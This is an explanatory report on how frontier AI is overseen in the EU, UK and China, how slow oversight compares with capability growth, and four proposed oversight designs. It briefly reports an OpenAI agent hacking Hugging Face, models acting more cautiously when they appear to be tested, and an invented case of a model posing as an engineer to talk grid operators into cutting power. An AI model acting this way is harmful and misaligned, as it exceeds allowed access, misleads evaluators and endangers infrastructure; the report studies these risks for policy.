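The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks but says little about how, so the AI Office organized the writing of a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the work, and they consulted developers, civil society and researchers. The code came out in July 2025, after about nine months. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

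This was far quicker than the almost three and a half years it took to get one harmonized standard cited for high-risk AI. The comparison is unfair to the standard, because the code is less precise and has less legal effect, but the difference is still large. The code also didn't require consensus among national standards bodies.

Developers had plenty of influence over the text. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the chairs. They didn't get everything they wanted, though. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, March 2025) called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafts and described mounting opposition from industry, but the requirement survived with exceptions.

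#### Who chooses the outside evaluators

Under the code, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The developer can skip the independent tests if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough.

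The developer appoints the evaluators and has to give them enough access, time and computing power. Access can include a version of the model with few safeguards, and the code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good security. They must also have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but the code doesn't specify how much fee income would make an evaluator dependent.

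Nobody accredits these evaluators. Soder and Oueslati had recommended exempting developers whose four-week search failed, and having the AI Office run an accreditation scheme. The final code has a very similar exemption but no accreditation scheme. A developer therefore judges for itself who is qualified and whether its search has failed. It must explain these decisions to the AI Office, which could object only after the developer has made them.

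The Office does learn a lot about the tests. The developer's report on each model must describe the access its evaluators had, unless they send the Office that information themselves. It must also include the evaluators' own reports if these are available and confidentiality allows.

The developer must send its report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report first. So the Office doesn't license models, and the public may have been using a model for three weeks before the Office sees all the evidence. The developer also sets its own limits for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and leave a safety margin.

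### The AI Office as enforcer

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel developers as well as ask them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including source code. It may do this if a developer's information is insufficient, or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.
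- It can require a developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that could exceed €9 billion. The EU's courts can review the fine. Developers don't have to sign the code. Those that don't, such as Meta, must show in another way that they comply with the act, and can expect more questions.

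The 2026 amendments also gave the Office some of the national authorities' work. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most other systems.

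The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for when these aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. An incident in July, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, prompted the Office to use those powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The requests asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

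On September 11 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the European Council, where member states' leaders meet, to ensure that the act is fully enforced and that the Commission follows its information requests with its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter objects that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

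#### One office or many authorities

For frontier models, the concentrated design has been faster. Within about 13 months of the code's publication, the Office was making formal demands under the code and the act, while parts of the high-risk system still lacked certifiers. The concentrated design also keeps information together, so the people who read a developer's safety report can compare it with the developer's incident reports and with competitors' submissions.

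However, the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit and assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would face the systemic-risk rules. On that assumption, 36 staff means about two to seven per developer. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the same staff could spend much of their time on models far less capable than the most advanced ones.

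A single office also gives outsiders only one body to pressure. If the Commission decides not to fine a developer under the act's rules for general-purpose models, no national authority can do so. The 60-member Scientific Panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model but can't make the Office act. Complaints and whistleblower reports also go to the Office.

The Commission has other goals that could make it lenient. It promotes European AI through subsidies and public computing centers, and the Office's lead scientific adviser works on innovation and adoption as well as testing models. The Commission also negotiates trade deals. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. That threat would be hard for a commissioner to ignore when deciding whether to fine one of those companies.

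Proposed procedural rules would give the European Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would stop a developer from escaping a fine by delaying an investigation, but it would also let the Commission keep a case open against a company through several generations of models.

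Splitting the Office among 27 countries would waste the few experts it has. It would make more sense to let the Scientific Panel see the developers' full reports, publish its warnings without the Office's permission, and require a written answer by a fixed date.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has a strong government body for testing AI models but no frontier AI regulator. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it doesn't certify them as safe, and developers make their own release decisions.

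AISI has attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which gives it expertise that regulators usually lack. The chairs of the EU code praised it for using headhunters, making trips to California and paying well above normal government salaries. Kwak's work on cultural capture predicts that hiring from a few companies also brings in their ways of thinking.

AISI depends on developers for access to their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading companies had not given it access before release, even though they had agreed at a summit the previous November to government testing. Later that year, however, AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release. Developers could still legally refuse access.

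The other parts of the British system have little connection to these tests. BSI develops standards and UKAS accredits certifiers, but their AI work mostly concerns how companies manage AI, so a developer wouldn't automatically lose a certificate over a bad result from AISI. The government also wrote a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which it meant to become the basis of a global standard. The European standards body ETSI published a specification based on the code in 2025. Because the government had already written the requirements, this took much less time than starting with a committee.

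Existing regulators have real powers, but each covers only part of the problem:

| Regulator | Conduct it can act against | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | Misuse of personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom | Failure to protect users of online services covered by the Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Misleading consumers, among other things | 10%, for breaches of consumer law |

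In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI. Snap improved its risk assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, but the case was about Snap's use of it. None of these regulators has a general power to inspect a frontier model for catastrophic dangers or to stop its release. The Competition and Markets Authority could probably act against a developer that lied to consumers about its safety tests, much as the Federal Trade Commission could in the United States, but it couldn't require any tests.

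In its *Government response on cyber security for AI*, the UK government repeated its commitment to put binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and to strengthen AISI. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

AISI doesn't depend on fees from developers, but its parent department wants their investment. In February 2025 the department announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services, on the same day it gave the institute its present name. It signed one with OpenAI that July. There is no evidence that these deals changed any test result. Still, a minister hoping for a new data center might prefer AISI to report a serious problem to the developer privately, and no statute guarantees the institute's right to publish.

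### China

China requires approval before a company offers a powerful chatbot to the public. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and is also the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued interim rules requiring generative AI services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. Officials call this a filing, but it works like a license because a company can't legally launch without completing it.

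The technical requirements come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, in which companies such as Alibaba and Huawei take part. Its February 2024 document on generative AI lists 31 risks and contains unusually precise tests:

- The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
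- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, including some on politically sensitive subjects.

A company can do this assessment itself or hire a testing laboratory. The company then applies to the provincial branch of the CAC, which reviews the documents and tests the model before passing the case to the national office. A revised version of the requirements became a national standard in November 2025. The standard is officially only recommended, but companies have little choice but to follow it because the CAC can reject their filings.

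Unlike most frontier AI frameworks, these requirements let a regulator measure a model against thresholds that the developer didn't choose. But they suit censorship and consumer protection better than catastrophic risk. A 90% pass rate is tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers but far too low for instructions on making a biological weapon. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make such weapons, but sets no test for these dangers.

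On paper, China separates the roles about as much as many Western countries do:

| Role | Body | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | The CAC and ministries write the rules; TC260 writes technical standards | The national standards administration and the CAC guide TC260 |
| Certification | The company or a laboratory does the first assessment; the CAC and its provincial branches decide | The Party's cyberspace commission |
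| Accreditation | The national accreditation service approves laboratories | The market regulator, which also contains the standards administration |
| Enforcement | The CAC, the police and other ministries | The government and the Party |

The Party leadership stands above all of these bodies, and above the courts that would hear a company's appeal. If it wants a model approved or blocked, none of them can refuse. The ministries do have different interests, though, and some bargaining takes place between them, mostly out of public view. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. By July, when the economic planning agency and the science ministry had joined as co-authors, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

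This system is fast. The government took about three months to turn its draft into final rules, and the first chatbots, including Baidu's, received approval within weeks of the rules taking effect in August 2023. TC260 published its detailed requirements less than five months after releasing a draft. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.

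Part of this speed comes from official discretion. The first companies got approval six months before TC260 finished its requirements, so they can't have known exactly what the tests would be. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models with many questions about political sensitivities and Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, and passing took months of guesswork and talking to other companies.

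State capture is hard to measure where the state defines the public interest, but the content of the standard is good evidence of it. The first category of risk in TC260's document is violation of "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the state or the socialist system. A government can reasonably ban calls to violence, but these rules also protect the ruling party from criticism. The staff who check for these violations could have spent that time looking for more dangerous abilities.

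The filing rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that isn't available to the public. A frontier AI developer could therefore train an extremely capable model and use it internally for months without filing anything. The rules also don't clearly cover a company that publishes a model for people abroad to download.

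## Whether divided oversight can keep up with frontier AI

Under China's approval system, a slow regulator delays a product's release. Frontier developers in the United States and Europe can release a model without waiting for approval, so if their overseers are slow, people will be using the model before the overseers have finished reviewing it.

### Where the time goes

Responding to a new danger takes six steps:

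1. Somebody notices the new capability. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR published this on November 5, 16 weeks later.
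2. A standard setter revises the requirement. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its first rules. The EU needed almost three and a half years to get from its request for AI standards to one with legal effect.
3. Somebody updates the test. In January, METR (2026) reported that its software tests contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. It published results on longer and harder tasks in November.
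4. An accreditor approves certifiers to use the test. ISO and IEC published their rules for certifiers of AI management systems 19 months after the standard itself.
5. A certifier checks the developer. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.
6. An enforcer acts on the result. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash.

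These examples come from very different systems, so adding up their times would be meaningless. But they suggest that the work within a step often takes longer than passing the result to the next body.

Separate bodies can save time if they work in parallel. Suppose it takes one month to notice a capability, six to revise the requirement, four to build a test, three to approve certifiers, two to check the developers and one to act. In sequence, this takes 17 months. If other bodies build the test and then approve certifiers while the standard setter revises the requirement, the total falls to 11 months, or 13 and a half if each of the five handovers adds two weeks. A single agency with enough staff could also work in parallel, and would avoid the handovers. But if the same few experts have to do every job, the work will still happen in sequence, however many bodies there are.

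Parallel work can also be wasted, because people who build a test before the requirement is final may have to rebuild it. Europe's standards committee took this risk when it began drafting standards for an unfinished law. Checking is easier to do in parallel. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single month-long exercise.

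Handovers probably cause the most delay when the next body can't see the evidence. An enforcer that receives only a summary has to demand the records before it can act.

### How much models change during a delay

These delays can be judged against the pace of AI progress. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6 during a delay of *t* months, or roughly 1,000 over three years.

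METR's January estimates were slower, at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days over the whole period it had measured. The table shows how much the choice matters:

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180-day rulemaking | 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Annual audit | 10-fold | 7-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Three-year standard | 1,000-fold | 330-fold | 48-fold |

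The length of the tasks an AI model can complete doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A model might give a terrorist crucial help in one short answer, while a model that can work alone for a week might have excellent safeguards. A tenfold increase in task length therefore doesn't mean ten times the risk, and a model could cross a dangerous threshold before its task length doubles or go through several doublings without crossing one.

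A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

The trend may also not hold. The best public models can now do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, so another thousandfold increase would mean tasks that take about 13 years of full-time work. Nobody could test people on enough tasks of that length to measure the trend. Progress may be slower outside the laboratory. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the task lengths estimated from METR's trend are 33 times longer than those AI reliably completes inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer than those inside Google. Epoch AI, a research group,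 found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

The doubling time looks fairly solid for the tasks METR uses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that it changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, though the time horizons could be off by a factor of more than two. The calculation can't show when a standard becomes unsafe. But even at the slowest rate in the table, detailed tests written for the next three years would have to cover models very different from today's.

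### Ways to shorten the delay

Legislators can keep the requirement fixed and let the methods change. A law might require that a model not substantially help beginners make a biological weapon, and leave the testing methods to a document that specialists update every few months. This removes the slow second step from most updates. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach by setting a general test of acceptable risk and letting independent verification organizations (IVOs) propose the methods. The bill also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks. Their advice on licenses could help the government recognize an obsolete method. But certifiers may disagree about what "substantially" means, so the methods document needs a threshold as well as a procedure.

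A mandatory review date forces officials to reconsider a rule but not to change it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a yearly review of the framework rules and a review every two years of the thresholds that decide which developers it covers. An expiry date puts more pressure on officials, but it could leave no rule in force if they can't agree on a new one. It would be safer to keep the old rule and let the developer's certificate expire instead, which would also give the developer a reason to want the update finished.

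An IVO can send a report triggered by new evidence without waiting for the next scheduled audit. If an important change happens at a random time, the next annual audit begins six months later on average. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO seven days to send a supplemental report, and METR's measure grows by less than 5% in that time. But the seven days start only when the IVO learns of the problem, so an IVO that visited twice a year could meet the deadline and still report a problem months after it arose.

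Continuous access addresses that problem by letting evaluators see test results and incident records as they appear. Brundage and colleagues would combine it with occasional deep reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". This access is voluntary, and a law would have to define what happens when a developer ends it.

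A regulator can also publish an interim technical specification, a short document that sets a test and a threshold until a committee finishes the full standard. China did something similar when it published its chatbot requirements 21 months before a revised version became a national standard. Fewer people review an interim document, so it is more likely to contain mistakes, and officials may leave it in force for years because replacing it takes a lot of work.

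### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what deep access can and can't achieve in a few months. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

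METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. In its main analysis, scores on a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

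Outsiders can't properly check this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since an account of how one company doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same. But redacting it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and only people who have seen the redacted text can tell which passages needed to be removed.

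The redactions matter a great deal for divided oversight, because a second body can correct the first only if it sees the same evidence. When a British House of Commons committee asked about them, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it couldn't provide the unredacted report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". It would be better to send the full report to a regulator that can protect secrets and to publish a redacted version, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for IVO assessments.

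Part of the delay in noticing a change comes from delay in disclosing it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August report said the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of 2, while the private version said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. The public learned about the private wording in November. If AI research sped up enough to halve METR's doubling time, task length would increase 100-fold between two annual audits instead of tenfold.

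### Limits that reorganization can't remove

#### Scarce experts

In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few evaluators come close to meeting that standard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. Developers also recruit from the same small group of people as evaluators. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

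Dividing the roles leaves each body with fewer specialists. If a country has 12 people who can judge how much a model helps with biological weapons, four bodies would get three each, and one resignation can stop a body's work. The bodies could borrow staff from a common pool, but they would all rely on the same people and repeat their mistakes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia to fill gaps in expertise, which makes better use of the available experts but doesn't train new ones.

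AI may eventually relieve the shortage. METR already used Anthropic's models to analyze data for its assessment, but when it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, AI seems to help developers with well-specified engineering more than it helps evaluators decide what to test.

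#### Dependence on developers

METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A legal right of entry would help, but access to documents isn't enough. Chiodo says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. But he also worries that auditors who work beside a company's staff become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors in companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", the problem that Kwak described in bank regulation. Regularly replacing the embedded team would reduce this risk, but each new team would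 have to learn the company from scratch.

#### Tests that models outgrow

Once models pass nearly all of a test, it stops being informative, and small technical choices start to affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Replacing a test also takes more work as models improve. If two people each attempt 50 tasks that take 40 hours each, they need 4,000 hours, or about two years of work for one person.

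Models may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognized the user, which makes the problem harder to detect.

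Some dangers have no good test to update, and faster handovers can't fix that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety.

#### Making developers wait

If oversight can't speed up, governments could slow the developers down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Amodei heads Anthropic, which would have to obey those limits but could also benefit if they slowed a rival that was catching up.

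A simpler version would forbid a developer to release a model, or use it widely inside the company, until the required checks were complete. A slow overseer would then cost the developer money instead of exposing the public to an unchecked model. Developers would press hard for quick approvals, and governments may give in to them. The EU postponed its deadlines for medical devices when stricter rules for certifiers created long queues.

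### Whether fast revision helps industry weaken the rules

Each time a standard is revised, lobbyists get another chance to weaken it, and large developers can afford to take part in more revisions than consumer groups can. If revisions are infrequent, any protections the public's representatives win at least stay in place for a few years.

How serious this is depends on whether a weakened rule stays weak. Suppose industry has a 10% chance of weakening a rule at each revision. If officials revise the rule once every three years, it is weak for an average of 3.6 months over those three years. If they revise it every six months and consider it afresh each time, the average is the same, because weak versions are more frequent but don't last as long. But if they revise it every six months and never reverse a weakening, the average rises to almost 11 months.

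The objection is therefore strongest when other groups can't afford to keep taking part. Paying them to attend would help, as the EU does for some standards work. Setting the acceptable level of risk in a law that changes slowly would also leave less to lobby over, but the technical details can matter just as much. For example, a test that gives the model fewer tools or less time will usually make it look safer, and few people outside the committee would notice the change.

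A regulator could also make it faster to tighten a test than to relax one. A stricter test could take effect immediately as an interim specification, but the regulator would have to consult fully and publish its reasons before relaxing a test. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite with its coverage thresholds, which the government could raise, narrowing the Act's coverage, but not lower.

Useless tests could pile up under this approach, since removing one counts as loosening the rules. The regulator could allow a new test to replace an old one quickly if independent evaluators first tried both on models with planted flaws and the new test caught every flaw the old one did.

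## Four complete designs tested on one case

People who want stronger oversight of frontier AI have proposed four broad designs, none of which is law. The first gives a public agency most of the work. The second leaves the checking to private auditors and creates a board to oversee them. The third makes licensed private regulators compete for developers' business. The fourth lets the industry regulate itself under government supervision. Their differences are easiest to see when something goes wrong, so this section follows one awkward case through all four.

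### A single public agency

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that refused couldn't deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

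The bill doesn't let the department block a model that does badly, so a developer that cooperates can release a model even if it fails every test. The department would send the developer a formal report and use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. The ban on deployment covers only access by people outside the company, so a developer could use the model internally without taking part, though it would still risk the fine.

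Later proposals add a power to block releases. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wants an "FAA for AI" that could stop a release from its first day. As Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports, Senate negotiators want a similar power. Anthropic (2026) sets out the most detailed version, as one of several options. Developers would have to assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to engage an outside evaluator. An agency could act if it found any of the following:

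- The developer hadn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluations itself, which would put nearly all the roles in one agency.

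Critics worry most about who would control such an agency. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency would be under political control. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

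Anthropic proposes limiting the agency's discretion. The law could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, forbid it to act on its own view of the risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. Developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court process. These limits would protect developers from a hostile agency, but they would not make a friendly agency act.

### Private auditors under an oversight board

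Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit would write standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. A government would give final approval to the standards, but the nonprofit could pay its staff more than a government agency can.

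Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove the board's members, so that no single government controlled the board. Its funding would also come from diverse sources, and many of its members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

This design disciplines auditors but doesn't make developers obey them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards for auditors to apply, but they don't recommend a particular way to fill the gap. Until a law requires audits, they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on governments refusing to buy unaudited AI for uses such as defense. They concede that purchasing rules won't reach every developer. The plan is a realistic way to build an auditing profession before Congress acts, but it is much weaker against a developer that has already decided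 to release something dangerous.

Auditors would also depend on developers' fees, at least at first. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below those levels, because there are so few clients. They call for progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying auditors.

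### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a system in which the government decides what outcome it wants and private regulators work out how to achieve it. The outcome could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods produce the outcome. Every company in the industry then has to buy the services of a licensed regulator.

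These regulators could do more than auditors, including writing detailed requirements, monitoring companies and penalizing violations. A bank regulator, for example, might build an AI tool that automatically samples each bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark think that AI governance needs such tools and that governments are unlikely to build them. Elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept, which Hadfield and Clark consider a question of values that industry committees shouldn't settle. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a license from each. Clark works at Anthropic, and Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI, so both had ties to companies that would buy these services.

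Companies would have a reason to choose the least demanding regulator, as New York's motorists did with garages. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by licensing only regulators that achieve the required outcome and by setting rules for how they compete. This could work well where failures are common. For example, a government could compare fraud at banks under two regulators after a year and see which regulator was careless.

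Judging regulators by their results doesn't work for rare disasters. Suppose one regulator keeps the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, while a lenient competitor allows 1 in 100. There is a better than even chance that neither will have had a catastrophe after 50 years. The government would have to judge their methods instead, and so would need the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation.

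### An industry body modeled on FINRA

A "FINRA for AI" would copy the private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the idea prominent in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update the tests regularly, perhaps quarterly at first.

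Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order for a similar organization, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Thomas gives the fullest account of how it could work:

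- Every American developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join.
- Technical staff would draft the rules and a board would approve them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove a governor.
- A federal supervisor, built from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to approve every rule. It could also ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.
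- Separate enforcement staff would audit developers. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use.
- The organization would handle lighter sanctions, while the supervisor could suspend a model or impose large fines.
- A levy on companies that provide computing power would pay for all this, including engineers at about $1 million a year.

Opponents don't want the industry to write its own rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea of a FINRA for AI but mentions the newspaper's earlier argument that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable.

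Thomas replies that the independent majority and the supervisor would keep the industry in check. He accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same salaries, funding and speed, but says it has never done so. The supervisor could also enforce the rules itself, partly because courts might object if a private body had exclusive power over its members. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree on this issue.

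Thomas's plan gives independent governors a majority, but the industry's say in choosing them makes that majority less independent. Each new independent governor needs majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants people whom both sides respect, although the rule would also let the industry reject anyone it expected to be troublesome.

### The disputed release

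The following case is invented. A developer plans to release a model in two weeks. The existing standard tests whether a model can break into a power company's computers, and this model can't. An assessor then runs a test the standard doesn't cover, in which the model phones trained operators in a simulated control room, poses as an engineer and asks them to disconnect part of the grid. The operators comply in 9 of 30 calls. The developer says the simulation was unrealistic. It supplies a third of the assessor's income, and it has allies in government who want the release to go ahead.

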